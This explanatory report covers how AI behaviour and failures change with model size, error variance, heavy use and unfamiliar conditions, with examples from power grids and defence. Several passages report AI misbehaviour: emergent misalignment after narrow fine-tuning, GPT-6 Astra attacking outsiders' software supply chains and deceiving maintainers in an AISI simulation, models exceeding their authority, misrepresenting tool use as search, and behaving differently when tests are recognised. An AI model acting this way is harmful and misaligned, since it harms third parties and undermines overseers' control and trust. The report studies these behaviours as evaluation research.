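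In one experiment, researchers took two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language model, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset some of the final parts of each model to random values and retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies of the smaller model couldn't produce a valid multiple-choice answer, while the rest did at least as well as guessing. Copies of the larger model consistently scored around the guessing level or better, so the outcome was more predictable for the larger model in this experiment.

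In an experiment on English grammar, by contrast, scores varied more among larger networks. Networks with three layers clustered around 70% on a test of how to turn statements into questions. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had settled on the wrong rule and applied it every time. The larger networks were better on average, but a buyer who got one that scored zero would have been worse off than with a small one. Together, the experiments suggest that chance matters most when a model is able to learn a skill but does not yet do so reliably. Growth could therefore raise the uncertainty about one skill while lowering it about another.

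These are small models. GPT-3 is 350 times the size of the smaller Qwen model, and resetting part of a model only imitates a fresh training run. Nobody trains 80 copies of a leading model, so it's unclear how far they would differ. The finding may be more directly useful for the specialised models in power grids, which are often cheap to train. An operator who retrains a fault detector could train twenty copies with different seeds and see whether they agree. (This differs from inconsistency between repeated attempts by one finished model.)

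### Tasks that do not follow the line

How often does performance on a task follow a neat trend? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks on which another group had tested models of various sizes. They checked whether scores rose along a simple, predictable line as the loss fell. This happened on 18 tasks, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five types:

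- Inverse scaling: scores get worse as the model improves in general.
- Nonmonotonic scaling: scores change direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- Noisy scaling: there is a trend, but individual results scatter widely around it.
- Trendless scaling: scores show no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough scaling: scores stay flat and then climb steeply, so the flat part gives little warning of the climb.

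Only the last type resembles an emergent ability. Inverse scaling may be more worrying for an operator who assumes that an upgrade cannot make things worse. An early example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common false beliefs. Wei and colleagues recount that larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat the falsehoods. The largest Gopher model later scored more than 20% above chance on a multiple-choice version, so extending GPT-3's trend would also have given a wrong prediction. The test used questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, which probably made GPT-3's results look worse than they would on ordinary questions.

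Differences between random seeds may explain some reversals in performance trends as models grow. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over part of the size range because fewer models succeeded, even though the successful ones kept getting better.

The 39% figure is uncertain because a task's type of trend can depend on the set-up. Lourie and colleagues found this when they compared ten of the tasks with results from a second project. Results on CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense, changed direction in one project but followed a clean line in the other, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other details. Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregular tasks might therefore look regular with more models or a better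 test.

The models in that second project had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues do not give the sizes of the models behind the main count. Many tasks may be too hard for small models, whose scores would then fluctuate around chance and show no trend. Lourie and colleagues also say that better methods may make scaling laws for tasks more reliable. A more recent paper, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), still describes predictions of task performance as much noisier than predictions of loss.

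### Forecasts for 2026 and what happened

Forecasts with dates on them are a better test of surprise because nobody can adjust them afterwards. In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted how well AI agents would do in January 2026. They used release dates to estimate each future model's general quality, as rated by people who compare pairs of answers, then converted that estimate into test scores. On past results, the method's typical error for the best models was about 10 percentage points.

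Most tests had two forecasts. The lower one assumed a simple set of tools around the model, and the higher one assumed the best published tools. Tools can make a large difference even when the model's size stays the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, fixed about 33% of the software bugs in a test called SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools and 62% with the best ones.

Forecasts for January 2026 ranged from 54% to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 shortly before then and reported a score of 80.9%, according to Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.5 Benchmarks*. The higher forecast was about six percentage points too high, which is well within the method's usual error.

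The forecasts for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, were 55% and 66%. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's cyber tests, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 89% on the first attempt. Anthropic used only 35 of the challenges, but even if Opus 4.5 had failed the other five, it would have scored about 78%, still above both forecasts.

Pimpale and colleagues had expected agents to reach 90% on Cybench around December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April. The same summary gives Claude Opus 4.6 a perfect score on the 35 challenges, which guarantees at least 87.5% on the full set. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model is dated February, two months before the interval began. AI World disagrees about the details and says that Opus 4.6 needed up to 30 attempts per challenge, while a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved them all at the first attempt. On either account, progress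 in hacking was much faster than the central forecast. (Cybench has now run out of hard tasks for the best models, so it can't show any further gains.)

A larger model may not have caused this. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on Cybench with one attempt per challenge than Claude Opus 4.1 did with ten. Anthropic has generally sold Sonnet as the smaller of the two lines, although it doesn't publish their sizes. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. They based their forecasts on release dates, partly because companies no longer disclose how much computing power goes into their leading models. Their results therefore show how well people predict progress over time, but are weak evidence about the effect of size.

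Some forecasts cover such a long period that almost any result would fit them. The same group expected agents to match experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. That range is too wide for an organisation to use in planning.

### Whether such surprises become more common with size

Unexpected abilities do occur, but none of these studies shows that they become more frequent as models grow. To show that, researchers would need to take a series of models that differ only in size and record their predictions for each one before testing it.

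Wei and colleagues' list could give the misleading impression that new abilities appear mostly in the largest models. Their summary table has 22 entries with a definite model size, and 16 of them are at 52 billion parameters or more. But researchers chose these tasks because smaller models had failed at them, so skills that a tiny model already had could not get onto the list. MMLU also appears three times. The table also reflects where researchers looked, since most of the research on new techniques was being done on large models.

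Lourie and colleagues counted irregular tasks across a range of models, so their study cannot show whether irregularity is more common in larger models than in smaller ones. Zhao and colleagues compared sizes directly and found that, as models grew, the spread of results narrowed in one experiment and widened in another.

Ganguli and colleagues make the best case that surprises become more numerous as models grow, arguing that larger models have more abilities to discover. This seems plausible for the number of distinct kinds of surprise, and an operator who replaces a narrow model with a general one should expect more of them. That doesn't necessarily make a given use more likely to go wrong, because most of the new skills may never come up in that operator's work.

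Keeping a model the same size would not prevent these surprises either. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* points out that further training after the main run can change a model's abilities substantially, and better tools can do the same. An operator that repeats its tests only when the supplier announces a bigger model would miss both kinds of change.

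## Whether larger models err less often but less predictably

A utility that upgrades its language model usually gets one that makes fewer mistakes, but its staff also need to know what kinds of mistakes remain. If the old model always misread one type of relay alarm, they could write a warning about it. A new model that makes half as many mistakes, scattered over every type of alarm, might be harder to supervise.

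A model's mistakes can be hard to predict because it gives different answers to the same question, or because it fails on tasks that look no different from those it gets right. Researchers have measured the first problem more precisely, by splitting a model's error into consistent and inconsistent parts.

### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Many worries about very capable AI assume that it would pursue a single goal, perhaps the wrong one, with great consistency. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this assumption, pointing out that humans are apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet and often behave inconsistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study on which he also worked, looked for the same pattern in the errors of language models. They used a standard formula from statistics:

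error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, where all its error comes from inconsistency between attempts. Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues asked one trained model the same question many times.

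Error-incoherence can be calculated for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a power line is live, by counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If the right answer is yes, a model that answers yes in 70 attempts out of 100 has an average of 0.7 and a squared bias of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and its total error is 0.30, so its error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30 = 70%. A worse model that answers yes only 20 times has a squared bias of 0.64, a variance of 0.16 and an error-incoherence of 20%.

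In this simple case, error-incoherence equals the share of correct answers, so a model that improves on the question automatically scores as more incoherent. The link is weaker over a large set of questions, because a few questions that the model always gets wrong can account for most of its error.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question. They used the multiple-choice sets MMLU and GPQA (which tests scientific reasoning), and the bug-fixing test SWE-bench, where automatic checks show which parts of an agent's fix work. They also asked about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Some of the safety questions were open-ended, with no single right answer, so for those they measured only how much the responses varied in meaning.

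The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The research dates from summer 2025, so it doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026.

### Longer reasoning and longer tasks

These models write out their reasoning before they answer. Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by the average length of that reasoning and found that errors were less consistent where it was longer, for every model and type of task. They found the same pattern in the coding agents, where they counted actions instead of words. When they asked Sonnet 4 an open question about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

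Models also write more when a question is hard, so difficulty might explain the result. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were substantially less consistent.

This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but it doesn't prove that length causes the inconsistency. Some questions may have one wrong answer that is easy to justify in a few lines and several others that need a long argument. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. Telling the models to reason for longer also improved their performance and slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. If length simply caused the inconsistency, error-incoherence should have increased.

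An operator would therefore be unwise to make a model think less in the hope of steadier answers. An unusually long run may still be a useful warning. If an agent normally checks a substation's settings in 20 steps but takes 60 one day, the operator would probably be right to check its result more carefully.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that results vary more in longer attempts because small variations accumulate unless something corrects them, but they did not test this explanation. Suppose an inspection drone estimates its position from its own movements, and each leg of the flight adds an independent error of about 10 centimetres. Because independent errors partly cancel, the total error grows with the square root of the number of legs, and after 100 legs it is typically about a metre. If the drone can correct its position against a pylon after every ten legs, the error typically reaches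 only about 30 centimetres before each correction. An agent that changes settings on a live network may have no similar reference to check against, and it may be unable to undo its earlier changes.

Longer tasks can also raise the failure rate even as models improve. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will complete a 100-step job 37% of the time. If its successor makes half as many mistakes per step and is therefore given 400-step jobs, it will complete only 13% of them. These figures are too pessimistic because real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, but staff could still see more failures after upgrading to a more reliable model if they give it longer jobs.

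### What happened as the models grew

The results for model size were much less clear. Hägele and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes and ranked the questions' difficulty by how long the largest model reasoned about them. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy.

Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so inconsistency made up a larger share of the remaining error. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. When the researchers sorted GPQA questions by reasoning length, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at each length, even though the larger ones got more answers right.

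They also trained small models of their own on the artificial task of imitating a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, and here too bias fell much faster than variance. The models seem to have learned where the lowest point was before they learned to approach it steadily.

Neither experiment shows that a larger model gives more inconsistent answers in total, because error-incoherence is a share. The following invented figures show how far the share and the amount can diverge:

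| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 60% |

The newer model makes fewer errors of both kinds, consistent and inconsistent, even though its error-incoherence has more than doubled. Its variance has fallen by 40%, so staff who repeated the same question would see less disagreement between the answers. Error-incoherence rose only because the consistent errors fell even faster. The variance row shows whether inconsistent mistakes are becoming more common.

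The share of error due to variance is more useful for choosing a remedy, because averaging several independent attempts reduces variance but not bias. Averaging ten attempts would reduce the newer model's error from 0.10 to about 0.05, but the older model's only from 0.40 to 0.31. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the principle with o4-mini, using 320 answers to each GPQA question. When they averaged the answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size.

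A control room could run a model several times and combine the outputs into a forecast or an alarm summary, though this takes more computation. The method is much harder to use for an agent that acts on equipment, because an action such as opening a circuit breaker cannot be repeated and averaged.

### Criticism of the measure

The study drew sharp criticism when it appeared, much of it about the word "incoherence", which the first version used on its own. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objected that readers would take the word in its ordinary sense of being unable to reason or pursue a goal, which the measure does not imply. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly accurate, yet nearly all its error would count as incoherent. A broken model that always gave the same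 wrong answer would count as completely coherent.

RobertM also accused the researchers of emphasising the results that suited them. In most of their experiments, consistency stayed the same or improved as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

The researchers accepted part of this in their replies. One wrote that the term had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Another apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper. Hägele and colleagues have since revised the post to describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

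They stood by the main findings. They called the effect of task length extremely robust, and said that error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of their three comparisons between systems. But one of those two was the artificial task with the mathematical surface. The other was a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Neither measures the errors of a language model doing useful work, so the critics have the stronger argument about size.

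The paper also argues that nobody should expect AI to pursue a goal consistently unless developers work hard to make it do so. RobertM objected that AI companies already do this by building systems to solve very difficult problems over long periods. One of the researchers answered that the companies are working to reduce the total error, not to change how it divides between bias and variance. This seems right, so progress on long tasks is compatible with variance making up either a larger or a smaller share of the error.

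A commenter on the post pointed out that variation is sometimes what the user wants. A patrol drone that flew the same route every night would be easy to avoid, so a good route planner varies the route. If a test treated only one route as correct, the measure would count that planner as incoherent.

### Mistakes on tasks that look easy

A model can also be perfectly consistent and still surprise its operators. If it misreads the same 1% of alarms every time, its error-incoherence is zero, but if nobody knows which alarms these are, each error will be unexpected the first time it matters.

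*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, all of which succeed 62.5% of the time. One does worse as the road gets more winding and another as the fog gets thicker. Two others fail in no simple pattern. A company could keep the first car off winding roads but would not know where to send those two. The paper argues that developers should put this kind of predictability ahead of performance.

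In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether several families of language models make their mistakes on the tasks people find harder, as people tend to expect. The models generally did better on questions that people found easy, but the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions that a user could count on them to answer correctly. Earlier models often avoided answering, while later ones more often gave plausible but wrong answers, and people who checked the answers frequently missed these errors.

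The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models are several generations old. It also doesn't isolate the effect of size, since the later models had both more parameters and more training in following instructions. One of its results suggests that larger models are more predictable in at least one respect, because they reacted less to changes in the wording of a question, although some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty.

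More recent results for agents are similarly mixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents behave consistently from run to run, cope with small changes in their conditions, fail predictably, and avoid severe errors. They found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This does not show that better agents are less reliable, but it suggests that a buyer should ask for separate evidence on each point.

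### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Organisations often train a general model further on their own material, such as maintenance records. This can change its behaviour in areas the material doesn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws and not to mention them. The model then gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. Its other answers seemed normal, so someone checking it briefly could easily have missed the problem.

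Emergent misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but it also occurs in much smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used other training data, including bad medical advice, and produced the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The smallest size at which it appears therefore depends at least partly on the training data. These experiments show that the problem can occur across a wide range of sizes, but they don't establish that it becomes steadily more common as models grow. For an operator, checking the training data is likely to matter more than choosing a smaller model.

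### Two OpenAI models in a simulated test

One comparison from September 2026, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, appears to show misbehaviour increasing from one model to the next. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models simulated hacking exercises with a stated target and counted how often a model attacked outsiders it had not been asked to attack. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target relies on, which can harm everyone else who uses it.

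GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The still older GPT-5.5 never did, but it was tested on fewer of the scenarios. The attacks included deceiving the maintainers of the outside software.

Other language models simulated the network, the internet and the people on it, so no real system was at risk. Souly and colleagues used a model to write 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with up to 200 turns per run. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so that the researchers could imitate a late stage of a long task without running all of it. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, and AISI thinks they would probably have blocked much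 of the behaviour.

The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had most often provoked Astra in early testing. Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of these runs. The automatic reply was always to proceed using its best judgement, which Astra treated as approval in 44% of the runs. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so an operator who saw only the requests for permission might have concluded that Astra was the most cautious of the three models.

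In these ten scenarios, Astra acted against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, it did so in 4 of 49. That is a more than sixfold drop, whereas the change from Sol to Astra raised the rate of completed attacks less than fivefold. The two comparisons used different sets of scenarios, but they suggest that the wording of an instruction can matter as much as the choice of model.

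The gap between Astra and Sol is too large to dismiss as luck, and the choice of scenarios probably doesn't explain it either. If the 29.2% covers all 100 scenarios, leaving out the ten that most provoked Astra would lower it only to about 27%. More runs would make the figures for these models more precise, but they would not show what happens to models in general as they grow.

Astra and Sol also differ in many ways besides size, and OpenAI does not publish the size of either. It trained them differently and later released a GPT-6 version of Sol as well, so the comparison may mix a change of generation with a change of product line. In a later AISI test, Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). So Sol may have completed fewer attacks on outsiders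 partly because it was less capable. Souly and colleagues note that some runs ended with a model stuck at an early stage, which makes all their rates lower bounds.

A model that recognises a test as simulated may do things it would avoid in reality, or it may behave better because it infers that it is being watched. AISI thinks some of Astra's attacks may have occurred because the model recognised the simulation, but still regards the behaviour as concerning.

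OpenAI's own tests point in the opposite direction. After its agents broke into a real company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that in tests without the public product's safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

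Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about one task in 1,600 for Astra and one in 740 for Sol. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials, so even within a single test, which model misbehaves more often depends on the kind of misbehaviour counted.

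OpenAI has an interest in a good result, and six days after the launch it revised the card to warn that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. But its results and AISI's can both be accurate. AISI wrote its scenarios to draw out one kind of misbehaviour from models that seemed to have run out of legitimate options, while most of OpenAI's coding tasks were presumably routine. Astra could well be safer than Sol in ordinary work but more dangerous when it is stuck.

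The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed no obvious further rise. OpenAI reports in the model's card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to what people intend. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes the similar scores harder to trust.

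## How heavy use brings out rare behaviour

An AI system can produce more surprises without changing at all, simply because people use it more. Suppose each use has the same small chance *p* of going wrong in a particular way, and the uses are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in the next no more or less likely. The chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

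If *p* is one in a million, the chance rises from almost nothing to near certainty as use grows:

| Number of uses | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 10 |

A team that tries the system 1,000 times will almost certainly miss a failure this rare, but such a failure would probably have happened more than 50 times in GenAI.mil's first 57 million prompts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about public chatbots.

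Heavy use also reveals more kinds of failure, at least for a while. If a model had 1,000 separate faults, each appearing about once in a million uses, its operators would expect to have seen one of them after 1,000 uses, about 630 after 1 million, and nearly all after 10 million. Further use would keep producing failures, but few new kinds unless the model or its surroundings changed.

### Forecasting the worst inputs

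The formula treats every use alike, but some inputs are much more likely than others to cause a failure. The elicitation probability of an input is the chance that it produces a given behaviour when the model is sampled once. An average failure rate of one in a million could mean that every input has that chance of failing, or that one input in a million fails every time. In the second case, if a substation sent the same failing combination of alarms every night, it would get the same wrong summary each time.

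Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a test set of inputs like those the model will receive in service.
2. Sample many answers to each input and record what fraction show the unwanted behaviour. If 3 answers out of 500 do, the elicitation probability is about 0.6%.
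3. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the fraction of inputs that score at least as high, and fit a straight line through the ten points.
4. Extend the line to rarer inputs. For a service that will receive 100,000 inputs, read off the score that one input in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back into a probability.

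The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as record floods. Its effect is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose the riskiest 1% of test inputs have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% reach 1%. On a straight line, each tenfold step towards rarer inputs multiplies −log *p* by the same factor, which here is two-thirds:

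| Share of inputs | Elicitation probability they reach | −log₁₀ *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.1% | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1% | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% | 1.33 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 13% | 0.89 |

If the worst of 1,000 test inputs fails about once in 100 attempts, a tester who tries each input once might well see no failures. But the worst of 100,000 inputs in service would probably fail about once in eight attempts.

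### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested this on several of Anthropic's 2024 models, using questions meant to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Another model wrote 100,000 questions for each topic. The researchers used a small sample of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger one. When they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, some of which started with only 100 questions, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

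The forecasts for the worst question were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. This difference matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, but most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large factor often made little practical difference.

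For most of these tests, the researchers measured the chance of one exact sentence, which they could calculate with little compute from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller, more realistic test, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated the behaviour. In some cases, no question in the test set produced the keyword more than half the time, but one in the larger set did. The forecasts correctly predicted this 75% of the time.

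All these results assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of input in the same proportions. Jones and colleagues studied only what happens when the number of inputs grows, not what happens when users change their questions after seeing the answers.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user messages to a chatbot, drawn from those marked as toxic in a dataset. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and they found no trend with model size.

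Their explanation is that a small test can miss a whole kind of input. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the inputs. By the formula above, a test of 44 inputs has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary inputs gives no information about the attacks, even though both sets came from the same source. Jones and colleagues may have had fewer such misses because one model wrote all their questions on each topic from a single set of instructions, which probably made the questions fairly uniform.

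The forecasts were even less accurate when the deployment inputs differed in kind from the test inputs. When Schwarzer and Niekum built the test sets from only the mildest kind of attack and the deployment sets from the other kinds, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical forecast error roughly doubled. They could reduce the error again by training the model to have more predictable extremes, but they needed samples of the deployment inputs.

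*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a better result. It estimated the risk of harmful answers on 30% of a set of 7,725 questions and reliably predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. But the set consisted of 309 questions in 25 wordings each, and the split was random, so most of the questions in the 70% probably also appeared in the 30% with different wording.

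### A test on real traffic

OpenAI has tested how well past conversations predict a new model's misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new replies and later compared these rates with those of the released model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

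OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the typical forecast of how often a behaviour would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but it did so in about 35. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the live system. With a perfect simulation, changes in what people asked would have made the forecasts wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

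This is fairly good evidence that ordinary chat changes slowly enough for last month's traffic to predict next month's. It is weaker evidence about infrastructure or defence, because Williams and colleagues left out business accounts and traffic from other companies' software. They also warn that a new tool or a world event could change the mix of inputs.

The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service with 57 million prompts would still produce the behaviour about 285 times. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) reaches rarer behaviour by searching in stages. Each stage finds the worst fraction of a set of inputs and generates more inputs like those for the next stage. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. The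 paper applied this search to runaway and repetitive answers from 12 models and found that the estimates varied substantially with the source of the inputs. A model's failure rate is therefore incomplete without a description of what people were asking it.

### Emergencies on the grid

It is hard to assume that test conditions match real use in power grids, because the days that matter most are the rarest in the data. An operator might test a demand forecasting model on two mild years and then use it for ten. If a severe storm has a 10% chance of occurring in any one year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 65%.

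*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) tested models that forecast electricity demand on data from the winter storm that struck Texas in February 2021. A standard neural network gave ranges that should have contained the actual demand 90% of the time. During the storm they did so only 58% of the time, so demand fell outside them about four times as often as it should have. A model designed to estimate its own uncertainty widened its ranges as conditions became unfamiliar, and they contained the actual demand 89% of the time.

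More recent Texas data show a similar but smaller effect. In *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026), one network's average error was 2.2% over the whole test period and 4.3% during extreme events. Letting a model learn continuously from new data may not solve this. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) points out that an emergency provides few useful examples, that the correct values may arrive late, and that rapid updates can make a model unstable.

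An average can hide these failures. The US grid operator MISO uses a machine-learning model to predict high-risk days, so it can hold more generating capacity in reserve. One of its slides lists the model's accuracy for autumn 2025 as 92% overall and 0% on high-risk days, of which there appear to have been six. Predicting an ordinary day every time would have been about 93% accurate. After demand far exceeded forecasts in a December 2022 storm, an expert told S&P Global that average error was a "wholly inappropriate" measure for grid forecasts, because the size of the misses is what matters.

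AI sometimes performs well in unfamiliar conditions, however. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared AI weather models with a leading physics-based system. The AI models were better at forecasting record heat in every region and at every forecast range considered. Earlier studies found the opposite, but they compared single best guesses, whereas this one compared forecasts that give a probability for each outcome. The result does not cover cold, and grid operators must still work out how people will respond to the weather. Together with the Texas storm, it suggests that operators should prefer models whose forecasts include a measure of uncertainty.

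### From peace to war

Armed forces may use a system lightly for years and then extremely heavily overnight. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, with help from the Maven Smart System.

Suppose a vision model labels 100 images a day in peacetime and makes a dangerous mistake on average once in 100,000 images. The chance that the mistake occurs at least once in a year is about 31%. If war raises use to 10,000 images a day, the chance that it occurs within a month is 95%, even if the images are of the same kind.

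Wartime inputs will differ in kind from peacetime ones because the opponent chooses some of them. If a particular decoy always fools the model but appears in only one peacetime image in 10,000, it causes an error in one image in 10,000. An opponent who discovers this could put the decoy in one image in ten, raising that error rate a thousandfold without changing the model. Past inputs would then be a poor guide to how often the model will fail, and the most useful samples would arrive only after the fighting starts. Jones and colleagues suggest running their forecasts continuously on live inputs, which would at least show whether the riskiest inputs were getting worse.

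Heavy use can also weaken human review, because reviewers have less time for each detection. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance, so outsiders cannot compare its error rates in war and in exercises.

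### Many copies of one model

The formula for repeated use also assumes that failures are independent, but failures in copies of one model are not. Suppose 1,000 substations each run a copy, and each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of misreading its alarms on a given day. If the failures are independent, the operator should expect an average of one a day, with at least one on 63% of days. But if the same unusual date causes every copy to fail, all 1,000 copies misread their alarms on one day in 1,000 and none do on the other 999.

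Both cases average one failure a day. With the shared flaw, days with failures are much rarer but far worse, so an operator who assumed the failures were independent would overestimate the chance of any failure tomorrow and badly underestimate the chance of a disaster. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or an input, and no failure has to spread from one substation to another for this to happen.

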